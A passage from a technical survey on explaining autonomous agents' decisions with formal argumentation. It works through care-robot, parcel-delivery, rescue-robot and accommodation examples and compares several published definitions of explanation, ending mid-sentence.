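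| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Arguments it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | v(charge) | charge | none |
| X2 | v(warn) | warn | none |
| X3 | v(notify) | notify | none |
| X4 | v(seek task) | seek task | none |
| X5 | u7, v(warn) | not v(charge) | X1 |
| X6 | u7, v(notify) | not v(charge) | X1 |
| X7 | u4, v(seek task) | not v(charge) | X1 |
| X8 | u5, v(warn) | not v(notify) | X3, X6, X10 |
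| X9 | u7, v(warn) | not v(seek task) | X4, X7 |
| X10 | u7, v(notify) | not v(seek task) | X4, X7 |

X8 attacks three arguments because they all depend on the consequences of notifying being acceptable. It removes the recommendation to notify and the two arguments that use notifying as a better alternative to something else.

The care robot's ranking of values creates the attacks, whereas the delivery robot's ranking cancelled one. Warning attacks charging, but charging does not attack warning, even though the robot has to choose between them. No attack has to be deleted, so the fault in Hal's case cannot arise. The drawback is that the graph does not show the advantages of a rejected action. Charging would keep the robot ready for use, but this appears only in the table of scores.

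We can compute the grounded extension as before:

1. F(∅) = {X2, X5, X8, X9}. These four arguments rest on v(warn), and no argument concludes "not v(warn)", so nothing attacks them.
2. F({X2, X5, X8, X9}) = {X2, X5, X8, X9}. Members of the set attack each of the other six arguments, and nothing in the set attacks those members, so it defends nothing new.

The graph has no cycles, so this is also the only complete, preferred and stable extension. X2 is its only argument for an action, so the robot warns the patient. Liao and colleagues prove more generally that the actions accepted in at least one extension are exactly those that can come first in the robot's ordering, but the proof does not establish how the robot itself reaches its decision.

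### The published explanations

Liao and colleagues define an explanation for an accepted action and another for a rejected one. Their explanation of why the robot warns has two steps:

- X2, the argument for warning, is in the only extension.
- It is there because nothing attacks its assumption v(warn), which stands for the scores (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, −1, 0).

They take this to mean that a warning prevents enough harm to outweigh its failure to do the patient good and its intrusion on the patient's autonomy.

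Almost all of the information in this explanation comes from the scores. Whenever a single action ranks first, nothing attacks the argument for it, so the formal part of the explanation is the same whichever action that is. A patient who asks "why did you warn me?" learns very little from the reply that there was no counterargument.

The explanation of why the robot does not charge contains more, because it includes an attack:

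- X1, the argument for charging, is not in the extension.
- X5 attacks X1, and its premises, u7 and v(warn), are accepted.

Liao and colleagues also explain this in plain words. Warning satisfies the duty to minimise harm, which matters more than the readiness charging would provide, even though warning intrudes on the patient's autonomy. Both actions equally violate the duty to do good, so that duty doesn't affect the comparison.

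This answer is useful but leaves out part of the difference. Charging violates the duty to minimise harm, with a score of −1, so warning is better by 2 on that duty, not just 1. Clause u7 requires a difference of only 1, so warning would still rank above charging if charging were neutral on harm. A fuller explanation to the patient could include this.

The patient might also ask why harm should matter more than readiness. The framework does not explain this, because u7 is a fixed premise. Liao and colleagues allow in principle for challenges to the clauses, but for simplicity they treat only the consequences of actions as assumptions. An answer could come from the cases the robot learned the clause from. Anderson and Anderson point out that a program can trace each clause back to its cases and present them as further justification. Liao and colleagues leave this link to future work, so their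 explanation does not trace the clause back to the ethicists' judgements.

### What happens if the robot cannot warn?

If we remove warning from the available actions, X2, X5, X8 and X9 disappear, because all four depend on v(warn). The remaining arguments are X1, X3, X4, X6, X7 and X10.

1. F(∅) = {X3, X6, X10}. With X8 gone, nothing attacks these three arguments.
2. F({X3, X6, X10}) = {X3, X6, X10}. X6 attacks X1, and X10 attacks X4 and X7, so no other argument can enter.

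The robot now notifies the overseer. The formal explanation differs from the previous one only in its names. X3 is in the only extension because nothing attacks its assumption.

Notifying therefore ranked second, but the published explanation of the warning does not show why the robot preferred warning to notifying. The two actions have the same scores for minimising harm and for doing good, so the claim that preventing harm outweighs the drawbacks would justify either one. The principle ranks both above charging and seeking a task. A patient could reasonably want to know why the robot warned her first instead of contacting the overseer straight away. The simple answer, based on the scores, is that a warning intrudes less on her autonomy.

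In the published framework, only X8 compares warning with notifying, and it relies on clause u5. Clause u5 ranks one action above another if it is no worse on any duty, except that it may be worse by up to 1 on readiness. The action does not have to be better on any duty. So X8 gives a valid reason to rank warning above notifying, but u5 does not identify autonomy as the difference between them.

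### Three missing rules

Clause u3 does identify it. This clause requires an improvement of at least 1 on autonomy, and warning minus notifying is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which meets all seven bounds. By Liao and colleagues' definition, there should therefore be a second rule against notifying, but it is missing from their list.

A recalculation from the two tables finds nine principle rules between the four actions that have arguments, three more than Liao and colleagues list:

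| Higher-ranked action | Lower-ranked action | Difference in scores | Clause in the published list | Further clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Notify | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | u5 | u3 |
| Warn | Charge | (0, −1, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0) | u7 | u10 |
| Notify | Charge | (0, −1, 2, 0, 0, −2, 0) | u7 | u10 |
| Warn | Seek task | (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −1, 0) | u7 | none |
| Notify | Seek task | (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −2, 0) | u7 | none |
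| Seek task | Charge | (0, −2, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0) | u4 | none |

Like u7, clause u10 requires an improvement of at least 1 on harm, but it allows a smaller loss on doing good and a larger loss on immobility. Warning is worse than seeking a task by 2 on doing good, and u10 allows a loss of only 1, so u10 does not rank warning above seeking a task.

The three further rules produce three further arguments:

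- X11 uses u3 and v(warn) to conclude "not v(notify)".
- X12 uses u10 and v(warn) to conclude "not v(charge)".
- X13 uses u10 and v(notify) to conclude "not v(charge)".

Nothing attacks X11 or X12, so both enter the extension, while X8 and X11 attack X13 and keep it out. The extension becomes {X2, X5, X8, X9, X11, X12}. The robot still warns, and it still notifies if we remove warning. The omissions therefore don't change the decision, but they do affect the explanation. X5 and X12 can now equally serve as reasons for not charging, and the definition of an explanation requires only "an argument" that attacks the rejected one, without specifying which. For notifying, the choice matters because only X11 uses a clause that requires greater respect for autonomy.

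The definition also needs a small correction so that a principle rule always compares two different actions, as it does in the published list. An action compared with itself has a difference of 0 on every duty, which meets all the bounds of u5. As written, the definition would therefore create the rule "not v(warn) if u5 and v(warn)", and similar rules for the other actions. These rules would produce arguments that attack themselves and every other argument with the same assumption, so no action would be accepted.

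These results apply to the 2018 text. Liao, Anderson and Anderson published a later journal version, *Representation, justification, and explanation in a value-driven agent*, in 2020.

### Actions with no argument

Reminding the patient again is an obvious alternative to warning her, and she might well ask why the robot did not do so. The published framework cannot explain this, because Liao and colleagues define the explanation of a rejected action in terms of a rejected argument for it. Neither *remind* nor *engage* satisfies a duty in this situation, so neither has an argument in the graph, and neither is accepted, rejected or undecided.

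Liao and colleagues justify the omission by saying that an action that satisfies no duty is less preferable *a priori* than one that does. This causes no error in the main example, where *remind* and *engage* come last in the ordering, but the principle does not guarantee that such actions always come last. Suppose the robot could also stand still, with a score of 0 on every duty, and could neither warn nor notify. Clause u7 would rank standing still above charging and seeking a task, because standing still does better than either on harm. Standing still would also rank above *remind* and *engage*, so it would come first in the ordering. But it satisfies no duty, so it would get no argument. The omission would therefore change the recommended action to seeking a task, as well as changing the explanation.

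Which actions are missing also depends on the situation. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, show another table of scores for the same six actions:

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Minimise harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
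| Do good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the robot reminds the patient. Applying Liao and colleagues' method to this table, with their ten clauses, produces arguments only for charging, reminding and seeking a task. Clause u8 ranks reminding above the other two because it does more to honour the robot's commitments. The resulting framework can explain why the robot did not charge, but not why it did not warn or notify anyone, which an overseer might want to know.

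A simple fix is to give every action an assumption and an action rule, as Liao and colleagues already do when no action satisfies any duty. In the main example, the principle already contains the reasons the new arguments would need. Warning ranks above *remind* under u7, u8 and u10, and above *engage* under u7 and u10. The arguments for *remind* and *engage* would then have accepted attackers, and the robot could explain that it did not repeat the reminder because a warning does more to prevent harm. Nothing would attack the argument for warning, so the robot's choice would not change.

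### When the battery readings conflict

So far, the robot has treated its perceptions as facts. Liao and colleagues add a situation in which it perceives that its battery is both fully charged and low, and also that the battery is abnormal. The original robot cannot recognise the conflict, so they build a separate framework to decide what the robot should believe before it compares its actions.

The assumptions in this framework are "full", "low" and "not abnormal", and there are three rules:

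- If the battery is low, it is not full.
- If the battery is full and not abnormal, it is not low.
- The battery is abnormal.

These produce six arguments:

| Argument | Assumptions | Conclusion | Arguments it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 | full | full | none |
| Y2 | low | low | none |
| Y3 | not abnormal | not abnormal | none |
| Y4 | low | not full | Y1, Y5 |
| Y5 | full, not abnormal | not low | Y2, Y4 |
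| Y6 | none | abnormal | Y3, Y5 |

The grounded extension builds up as follows:

1. F(∅) = {Y6}. Y6 makes no assumptions, so nothing can attack it.
2. F({Y6}) = {Y2, Y4, Y6}. Y5 is the only attacker of Y2 and Y4, and Y6 attacks Y5.
3. F({Y2, Y4, Y6}) = {Y2, Y4, Y6}. Y4 keeps out Y1 and Y5, and Y6 keeps out Y3.

The robot concludes that its battery is low and abnormal. Liao and colleagues reach the same extension, but they infer that it is unique because they describe the graph as acyclic. The graph has a cycle, since Y4 and Y5 attack each other. The extension is still unique because every complete extension contains the grounded one, and here the grounded extension attacks every argument outside it, so nothing can be added without a conflict.

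Their explanation of why the robot believes the "low" reading is that Y4 and Y6 both defend Y2. Y6 is the more informative defence because it supports the reading independently, whereas Y4 already assumes that the battery is low. Without Y6, Y4 and Y5 would be deadlocked, and there would be two preferred extensions, one for each reading. An explanation for a technician should therefore start with the abnormal battery.

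The technician might still ask why an abnormal battery casts doubt on the "full" reading and not on the "low" one. The rules require a normal battery for the step from "full" to "not low", but not for the step from "low" to "not full". Liao and colleagues describe these rules as reasonable, but the framework contains no argument for treating the readings differently.

Once the robot has settled on "low", the decision tree raises charging's readiness score from 1 to 2 and lowers *remind* and *engage* from −1 to −2. The other scores stay the same. Liao and colleagues carry over the same action and principle rules, although a recalculation shows that charging now also ranks above seeking a task, under u9, which leaves those two actions tied.

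The robot still warns the patient. Clause u7 places no limit on the loss of readiness, so no readiness score could make charging rank above warning if the other scores stay the same. The robot would also have warned her if it had believed the "full" reading, as it did in the main example. The battery dispute therefore helps explain what the robot believes about its battery, but not why it warns the patient.

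## Which arguments belong in the explanation of a chosen or rejected action?

An extension often contains arguments unrelated to the action someone is asking about. In *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, Fan and Toni (2015) therefore object to explaining an argument by saying that it belongs to a "good" set. This explanation is true, but it doesn't tell the recipient which members of the set matter.

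In their example, an agent has to choose between a college's student accommodation, the John Howard Hotel and the Ritz. It wants somewhere cheap and quiet. Its framework has seven arguments, which we can name as follows:

- *College*: choose the student accommodation.
- *Howard*: why not the John Howard? This attacks *College*.
- *Ritz*: why not the Ritz? This also attacks *College*.
- *Noisy*: the John Howard is not quiet. This attacks *Howard*.
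- *Full*: the Ritz has no rooms left. This attacks *Ritz*.
- *Expensive*: neither hotel is cheap. This attacks both *Howard* and *Ritz*.
- *Transport*: London has good public transport. This attacks nothing, and nothing attacks it.

All four semantics give the same extension, {*College*, *Noisy*, *Full*, *Expensive*, *Transport*}. An explanation listing the whole set would include public transport, which is irrelevant to the choice.

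### Related admissible sets

Fan and Toni exclude such arguments by requiring every member of an explanation to defend the argument it explains. In their sense, X defends Y if X attacks an attacker of Y, or if a chain of such steps leads from X to Y. Every argument also defends itself. This is looser than the defence used to define extensions, because X does not have to attack every attacker of Y.

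A set is *related admissible* if it is admissible and all its members defend the same argument in the set, called the topic. An explanation of an argument is a related admissible set with that argument as its topic. *College* has five explanations, which Fan and Toni classify by size:

- A *minimal* explanation has the fewest arguments. Here it is {*College*, *Expensive*}.
- A *compact* explanation has no smaller explanation inside it. Here there are two, {*College*, *Expensive*} and {*College*, *Noisy*, *Full*}.
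- A *maximal* explanation has the most arguments, and a *verbose* explanation is not part of any larger one. Here both are {*College*, *Noisy*, *Full*, *Expensive*}.

The minimal explanation is not always the most useful. A guest whose employer is paying would rather hear that one hotel is noisy and the other is full than that both are expensive. Counting arguments also makes the result depend on how the designer divided them up. If *Expensive* were split into two arguments, one about each hotel, the explanation based on price alone would be one of four tied for the smallest.

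To compute explanations, Fan and Toni use *dispute trees*, which set out a debate between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent starts with *College*. The opponent replies with every argument that attacks it, the proponent answers each reply with one argument that attacks that reply, and so on. If every reply has an answer and no argument appears on both sides, the proponent succeeds, and the proponent's arguments form an explanation. *College* has four successful trees, because there are two possible answers to *Howard* and two to *Ritz*. A tree also shows which answer goes with which reply, which the set of the proponent's arguments does not.

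By this definition, an argument has an explanation exactly when some admissible set contains it. *Howard* has no explanation because nothing can defend it against *Noisy*. The agent can therefore explain why it chose the student accommodation, but not why it rejected the John Howard.

### Defenders and unanswered attackers

Borg and Bex define explanations for both accepted and rejected arguments. Their 2020 paper uses a framework of seven arguments with no content. We can read A as the argument for taking an action, such as a robot delivering a parcel to someone in a meeting room:

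- A: take the parcel into the room.
- B: stay out, because going in would interrupt a meeting.
- C: the meeting has been cancelled, according to the calendar.
- D: the meeting is going ahead, according to its organiser.
- E: the recipient asked for the parcel to be brought in even during a meeting.
- F: that request was about a different parcel.
- G: that request was about this parcel.

B attacks A, and both C and E attack B. F attacks E. C and D attack each other, and so do F and G.

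Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. To find the preferred extensions, we choose between C and D and between F and G, and the rest follows:

1. With C and G, C attacks B, and G defends E against F. The extension is {A, C, E, G}.
2. With C and F, F keeps E out, but C still attacks B. The extension is {A, C, F}.
3. With D and G, D keeps C out, but G defends E, which attacks B. The extension is {A, D, E, G}.
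4. With D and F, both attackers of B are out, so B stays in and keeps A out. The extension is {B, D, F}.

Borg and Bex count indirect attackers and defenders as well as direct ones. If a path of attacks leads from X to Y, then X defends Y when the number of attacks is even and attacks Y when it is odd. For example, C defends A in two steps, through B, and F attacks A in three steps, through E and B.

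They explain an argument relative to a particular extension. If the extension contains the argument, the explanation is the set of the argument's direct and indirect defenders in that extension. If it does not, the explanation is the set of the argument's direct and indirect attackers that no member of the extension attacks.

| Preferred extension | Status of A | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| {A, C, E, G} | accepted | {C, E, G} |
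| {A, C, F} | accepted | {C} |
| {A, D, E, G} | accepted | {E, G} |
| {B, D, F} | rejected | {B, D, F} |

In {A, C, F}, the robot goes in because the meeting has been cancelled. In {B, D, F}, it stays out because going in would interrupt a meeting, the organiser says the meeting is going ahead, and the request was about another parcel. Wherever A is accepted, its explanation is also the explanation of B's rejection, so the question of why the robot went in has the same answer as the question of why it overruled the objection.

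These definitions also give different explanations for the two delivery robots that both had the extension {*Dry*, *Short*}. The explanation of *Short* is {*Dry*} for the robot that puts safety first and empty for the robot that puts punctuality first.

Borg and Bex (2024) prove in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation* that an accepted argument has an empty explanation exactly when nothing attacks it. They suggest adding a statement to the empty explanation, for example that there was no conflict and so no defence was necessary. This works for the care robot's argument for warning, which never had an attacker, but it would mislead people about the punctual delivery robot, because *Long* attacked *Short* and only the ranking of values cancelled that attack.

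The explanation of a rejection can also fail to show whether the robot accepted an objection or could not decide whether to accept it. Under grounded semantics, the extension is empty and A is undecided, but A's explanation is {B, D, F}, the same as in the preferred extension that accepts B. Adding Caminada's label, "out" or "undecided", would distinguish the two cases.

An explanation may include arguments that have no effect on the outcome. In the care robot's published framework, the definition explains the rejection of charging with {X5, X8}. X5 attacks the argument for charging directly. X8, which ranks warning above notifying the overseer, is included only because it defends X7, another attacker of the argument for charging, against X10. But X9 also attacks X7, so X7 stays out of the extension even with X8's defense, and X8 has no effect on the rejection. The same argument can also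 help explain why one extension contains an action and why another does not, as in an example from Borg and Bex's 2024 paper.

The 2024 paper also corrects a problem in how arguments that are in every extension are explained. The 2020 definition merges their defenders from all the extensions into one set. In the medical example where both preferred extensions include monitoring, the merged set would give both drugs as the reason for monitoring, although no extension contains both. The 2024 definition keeps a separate set of defenders for each extension.

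### Sufficient and necessary reasons

The explanation {C, E, G} does not show which of its reasons the robot could do without. Research on human explanation suggests that people select reasons partly by simplicity, necessity and sufficiency, and Borg and Bex adapt these criteria to argumentation. They call an argument *relevant* to A if it directly or indirectly attacks or defends A and does not attack itself. They then define two kinds of reason for accepting A:

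- A set of relevant arguments is *sufficient* if it is conflict-free and defends A against all its attackers.
- A relevant argument is *necessary* if every admissible set that contains A also contains that argument.

{C} is sufficient for A, because C attacks B and defends itself against D. {E, G} is also sufficient, because E attacks B and G defends E against F. Borg and Bex's example lists {E} instead of {E, G}, but they state that every sufficient set is admissible. {E} is not admissible, since it has no defence against F.

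The sets {C} and {E, G} are each sufficient for A. None of these three arguments is necessary for A, because {A, C} and {A, E, G} are both admissible and share only A. The argument G is both necessary and sufficient for E.

This affects what people can conclude from an explanation. If the robot says it went in because the meeting had been cancelled, it has given a sufficient reason. A listener might infer that it would otherwise have stayed out, which is wrong in {A, C, E, G} because the recipient's request would still have justified going in.

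A has no necessary argument, but it still needs at least one of C and E to defend it, since they are the only arguments that attack B. Borg and Bex define necessity for individual arguments, so their definition cannot express this requirement. An explanation could state directly that the robot needed either a cancelled meeting or permission to interrupt.

A sufficient set can also contain unnecessary arguments. {C, F} is sufficient, even though F counts against the action. Borg and Bex therefore look for minimal sufficient sets. {C} and {E, G} are both minimal in the sense that removing any argument leaves a set that is not sufficient, but only {C} has the fewest arguments. If the people in the room mainly want to know whether anyone gave the robot permission, {E, G} is the better explanation even though it is larger.

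### Explaining a rejection

Accepting B is sufficient for rejecting A because B attacks A directly. Accepting D and F together is also sufficient because they exclude B's two attackers, C and E. Neither is sufficient alone, because E could still prevent B from being accepted if only D is accepted, and C could if only F is accepted.

Borg and Bex test necessity differently for a rejection. They delete an argument from the framework and check whether the rejected argument becomes accepted. In the parcel example, A is not sceptically accepted, because the preferred extension {B, D, F} does not contain it. If we delete any one of B, D or F, A appears in every preferred extension, so each is necessary for A's rejection. The robot could use this test to tell its operator what to change. For example, if it could disregard the organiser's report, it would have a case for going in, whichever parcel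 the request was about.

The method gives no explanation when either of two objections is enough to reject an action. For example, the care robot has two overlapping reasons for not charging, X5 and X12. Deleting one leaves the other in place, so neither is necessary.

Borg and Bex also summarise two approaches to arguments that are in no admissible set. In a separate 2015 paper, Fan and Toni look for the smallest sets of arguments or attacks whose removal would make such an argument admissible. A set can have several members, so it can identify two objections that would both have to be removed. In *Explaining Non-acceptability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020), Saribatur, Wallner and Woltran instead look for a part of the framework in which the argument is rejected and stays rejected however much of the rest we add back.

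Neither approach applies to A in the original parcel example, because some admissible sets contain it. But suppose the calendar entry turns out to be a mistake, and nobody can support the claim that the request was about this parcel. C and G then disappear. F keeps E out, B has no other attacker, and no admissible set contains A. The three methods give different explanations:

| Method | Explanation of A's rejection | Question it answers |
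|---|---|---|
| Borg and Bex's unanswered attackers | {B, F} | Which objections still stand? |
| Fan and Toni's removal of arguments | {B} or {F} | What would have to change? |
| Saribatur, Wallner and Woltran's subframeworks | A, B and F, with B attacking A | Which part of the debate settles the matter? |

A and B alone are not enough for the last method, because adding E, which attacks B, would make A admissible again. Including F prevents this because F attacks E. The method is therefore useful when the recipient suspects that some other consideration could have justified the action.

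Removing arguments gives a more practical answer, but the framework contains no information about which changes are possible. An operator might be able to get a new request that covers this parcel, but may have no control over whether a meeting is taking place. The agent would need extra information to recommend one change over the other.

### Why this action and not that one?

People often ask why an agent took one action rather than another. Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, call the action taken the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. Their contrastive explanation contains the arguments that appear both in the explanation for accepting the fact and in the explanation for rejecting the foil. If the two explanations share no arguments, the contrastive explanation is the pair of them.

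In the accommodation example, the defenders of *College* are *Noisy*, *Full* and *Expensive*. The unanswered attackers of *Howard* are *Noisy* and *Expensive*, so these two explain why the agent chose the student accommodation rather than the John Howard. This explanation omits *Full*, which is about the Ritz's bookings and is irrelevant to a guest who asked about the John Howard. If the foil is the Ritz, the explanation is *Full* and *Expensive*.

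Borg and Bex use an adapted version of a system that helps the Dutch police identify fraudulent webshops. The argument that a particular shop is fraudulent faces two possible exceptions: someone has withdrawn the complaint, or the shop's web address is registered with the chamber of commerce. In the extension that accepts the argument, the withdrawal does not count because the police already know the owner, and the registration does not count because it was recently revoked. A full explanation has to cover both exceptions. If an officer asks why the shop is fraudulent rather than exempt because of the withdrawal, the contrastive explanation covers only the withdrawal.

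Naming a foil shortens the explanation only when some of the action's defenders are unrelated to the foil. In the parcel example, the reasons for A are the same as the reasons for rejecting B, so "why A rather than B?" has the same answer as "why A?".

Borg and Bex prove that the explanations of the fact and the foil always share an argument unless nothing attacks the fact, which leaves its explanation empty, or the fact attacks the foil neither directly nor indirectly. They consider a pair of explanations with no shared argument less meaningful, because it adds nothing to the two separate explanations. They therefore propose restricting contrastive questions to pairs of arguments that are never in the same extension and in which at least one attacks the other, directly or indirectly.

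This restriction would rule out asking the care robot why it warned the patient rather than recharging, which is a natural question. Neither recommendation attacks anything, because the comparison between them is in a separate argument, X5. Comparing the explanations of the two recommendations therefore does not give the patient the contrast they want. For a framework built this way, the explanation should start from the argument that compares the actions.

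The user may also leave the foil unstated. If someone asks why a bank refused a loan, the obvious alternative is approval, but a medical diagnosis may have many alternatives. Borg and Bex illustrate one solution, using all the direct attackers of the fact as foils. For *College*, these are the two rival hotels, which suits the question. For the parcel robot, the only direct attacker is the objection about the meeting, so a user who was wondering why the robot didn't leave the parcel at reception would get an answer to a different question.

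### Attaching reasons to accepted arguments

Liao and van der Torre (2020), in *Explanation Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, make the reasons part of the extension. Their *explanation semantics* labels each accepted argument with a set of accepted arguments that serves as its reason. This allows them to state general principles for a good reason and test whether the principles are compatible. They propose seven:

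- *Uniqueness*: an argument has only one label in a labelled extension.
- *Acceptance*: a label contains only accepted arguments.
- *Indirect defence*: starting from the label and repeatedly adding everything it defends eventually reaches the argument.
- *Direct defence*: the label itself defends the argument against every attacker.
- *Minimality*: no smaller part of the label would provide indirect defence.
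- *Transitivity*: if a label contains another argument, it also contains that argument's reasons.
- *Inheritance*: each reason for an argument is also a reason for one of the arguments that directly defend it.

Direct defence and minimality can conflict, as in the original drug case, where C attacks B and B attacks A. Direct defence requires A's label to include C, since only C attacks B. Minimality gives A an empty label, because repeated defence starting from the empty set already reaches A. Liao and van der Torre prove that, when minimality is combined with uniqueness, acceptance and indirect defence, every argument in the grounded extension has an empty label. The most securely supported arguments would then have no stated reasons. For someone who asks why the doctor should give D1, "because experts doubt the trial" is a better answer than an empty label, so direct defence, not minimality,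 suits this question.

In the parcel example, the labels can also separate an immediate reason from the reason behind it. For the extension {A, C, E, G}, direct defence and minimality allow the label {E} for A, because E attacks B. Transitivity rules out this label because E depends on G. It allows {G} instead, since G defends E, which defends A. Borg and Bex's sufficient set {E, G} includes both reasons: the recipient asked for the parcel, and the request was about this parcel.

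Liao and van der Torre also describe a person planning dinner, who chooses between meat and fish and between taking a taxi and driving. Fish and driving each attack red wine. Red wine attacks cola, and cola and water attack each other. One preferred extension contains meat, the taxi, red wine and water.

They list eight possible sets of labels for this extension, and in each one the reason for the wine is either the meat or the taxi. Their own definition of defence requires both, because choosing meat does not answer the objection to drinking and driving. The water then has three minimal reasons:

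- the wine, which rules out cola;
- the meat and the taxi together, which make the wine acceptable;
- the water itself, which attacks cola directly.

The wine cannot be given as a reason, because transitivity would require the label to include the wine's own reasons too, and minimality rules out the longer label. Yet "he is already having wine" is probably the most natural answer to someone who asks why he isn't having cola. Giving the water as its own reason adds no information except that the drink is a free choice in the framework. Only accepted arguments have labels, so the labels do not explain what is wrong with fish or driving.

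### Partial and complete explanations

All these definitions select particular arguments. An agent could instead describe the debate that led to its decision, including the arguments that lost. Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla (2020), in *Argumentation-Based Agents that Explain Their Decisions*, compare these approaches using a rescue robot that decides which goals to pursue. A goal has to pass through four stages:

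1. *Activation*: is there a reason to have the goal?
2. *Evaluation*: does anything make it impossible?
3. *Deliberation*: is it compatible with the other goals, or the most valuable of them?
4. *Checking*: does the robot have a plan, and are the conditions for carrying it out satisfied?

Each stage has its own argumentation framework, and the robot records the part of each framework that is relevant to each goal. A *partial explanation* combines the extensions that the robot selected at each stage. A *complete explanation* also contains the rejected arguments and the attacks.

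The robot finds a man with a broken arm and must either take him to hospital or send him to a shelter. A broken bone normally counts as a severe injury, but a broken arm normally does not. An open fracture always counts as severe, and the man has one. The robot takes him to hospital, and someone later asks why it did not send him to the shelter.

The partial explanation is that the man had an open fracture of the arm, so he was severely injured and needed to go to hospital. The complete explanation adds that the robot had a reason to consider the injury minor, since it was only a broken arm, but the open fracture overrode that reason. A relative who wants to know why the man is in hospital probably needs only the partial explanation, while a supervisor checking whether the robot considered the shelter needs the complete one.

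Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues acknowledge that the partial explanation does not fully clarify why the robot rejected the shelter. By their definition, a partial explanation contains only accepted arguments, so it cannot include the rejected argument for the shelter. Their printed example includes that argument, but the extension the example is drawn from does not. The complete explanation for the hospital also answers only half the question, so the robot has to combine it with the record for the shelter.

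When a goal fails for lack of support, the records do not contain the reason. The robot had also received a request for help in another area. That goal passed activation and evaluation but not deliberation, because the hospital goal was the most valuable and the robot had no argument for choosing the other one. The record for that stage is an empty framework, so even a complete explanation gives no reason why the robot did not respond to the request, just as the care robot could not explain why it did not repeat its reminder.

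An explanation can include such a reason if it treats preferences as a separate type of information. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) does this without argumentation, for agents that decide using beliefs, desires and intentions. Its answer to "why did you do X?" consists of the goal that X served, the relevant beliefs, and *valuings*, which are statements that the agent preferred one option to another. For the rescue robot, a valuing could be that taking the injured man to hospital mattered more than going to the other area.

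Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues' sample answers also leave out the evaluation stage, although their definitions include every stage. At that stage, the robot had conflicting information about whether the hospital had a bed. One preferred extension contained an argument that a new supply had made a bed available, and the other contained arguments that there was no bed and that the robot should drop the goal. The robot selected the first because the second would have blocked its goal.

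If the partial explanation covered this stage, it would include the claim that a bed was available but omit the evidence against it. The complete explanation would include the conflicting evidence, but not why the robot accepted one report over the other. The supervisor would need to know that the robot had no better evidence for the bed than against it, and accepted that there was one so that it could keep its goal. Prakken's separate treatment of facts and actions prevents this wishful thinking. Under grounded semantics, the robot would have left undecided whether a bed was available.

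## What can be explained when several actions are defensible, or none is?

Like the rescue robot, the care robot can have two preferred extensions, but here they differ over what to do. Once the robot has decided that its battery is low, charging and seeking a task are equally defensible.

### A tie between charging and seeking a task

With a low battery, charging scores (0, 2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0) on the seven duties, and seeking a task scores (0, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting in both directions gives:

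| Comparison | Difference in scores | Only clause it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Charge minus seek task | (0, 3, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0) | u9 |
| Seek task minus charge | (0, −3, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0) | u4 |

Clause u9 ranks an action higher if it is at least 3 better on readiness and at most 2 worse on doing good. Clause u4 ranks an action higher if it is at least 1 better on doing good and at most 3 worse on readiness. Both apply here, u9 in favour of charging and u4 in favour of seeking a task, so each action ranks above the other. In the main example, where the battery was full, charging was only 2 better on readiness, so u9 did not apply and seeking a task ranked higher.

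Liao and colleagues conclude that when two clauses disagree in this way, there is "no ethical justification to choose one over the other". The tie doesn't matter as long as the robot can warn the patient.

But suppose the robot can neither warn the patient nor notify the overseer. *Remind* and *engage* rank below the two remaining actions and still have no arguments. That leaves four arguments, including a new one, X14, for the rule that Liao and colleagues missed:

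| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Arguments it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | v(charge) | charge | none |
| X4 | v(seek task) | seek task | none |
| X7 | u4, v(seek task) | not v(charge) | X1, X14 |
| X14 | u9, v(charge) | not v(seek task) | X4, X7 |

Every argument has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. The set {X1, X14} is admissible because only X7 attacks its members, and X14 attacks X7. By the same reasoning, {X4, X7} is admissible. Adding any other argument to either set would create a conflict, so these are the two preferred extensions. Each action is therefore credulously but not sceptically accepted.

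The robot still has to act. It sorts its actions, so its choice may depend on how the sorting routine handles ties. For example, the routine might keep the order in which a programmer listed the actions. The robot could also toss a coin. Neither method appears in the framework. Kampik and Gabbay's *Explainable Reasoning in Face of Contradictions* discusses agents that break ties by something as arbitrary as the names of the arguments. It also mentions using an argument's date or source, which would at least give the agent a reason to report.

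Suppose the robot charges, and someone asks why it charged rather than seeking a task. Borg and Bex's contrastive explanation is {X14}: charging does much more for the robot's readiness. This is true, but if the robot had sought a task, the same method would have returned {X7}, that seeking a task does more good. Each answer omits that the other action was equally defensible. An honest explanation would be: "I could defend either action. Charging does more for my readiness and seeking a task does more good, and my rules do not settle which matters more here. I charged because charging comes first in my list."

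Liao and colleagues' own definitions provide only part of this. With them, the robot can explain that charging is in one of the extensions because X14 counters its attacker. But Liao and colleagues define a rejected action as one in no extension, so seeking a task is not rejected, and the robot cannot explain why it didn't do it. The tie is also an exception to their result that an action is credulously accepted exactly when it can come first in the robot's ordering. They state this result for all four semantics, but under grounded semantics neither action is accepted, although either can come first.

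### Three kinds of rejection

An action that the agent did not take can be in one of three positions, provided there is at least one extension:

- *Defeated*: every extension attacks the argument for it.
- *Undecided*: no extension contains the argument, but at least one does not attack it either.
- *Defensible but not picked*: at least one extension contains the argument, but the agent acted on a different one.

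If someone asks about a defeated action, the agent can name the objection that defeated it. If the action was undecided, the agent should describe the conflict it could not resolve. If the action was defensible, the agent should say so and explain why it chose another.

The choice of semantics can move an action from one position to another. In the medical example with two rival drugs, both drugs count against sending the patient home without medication. The three positions then work out as follows:

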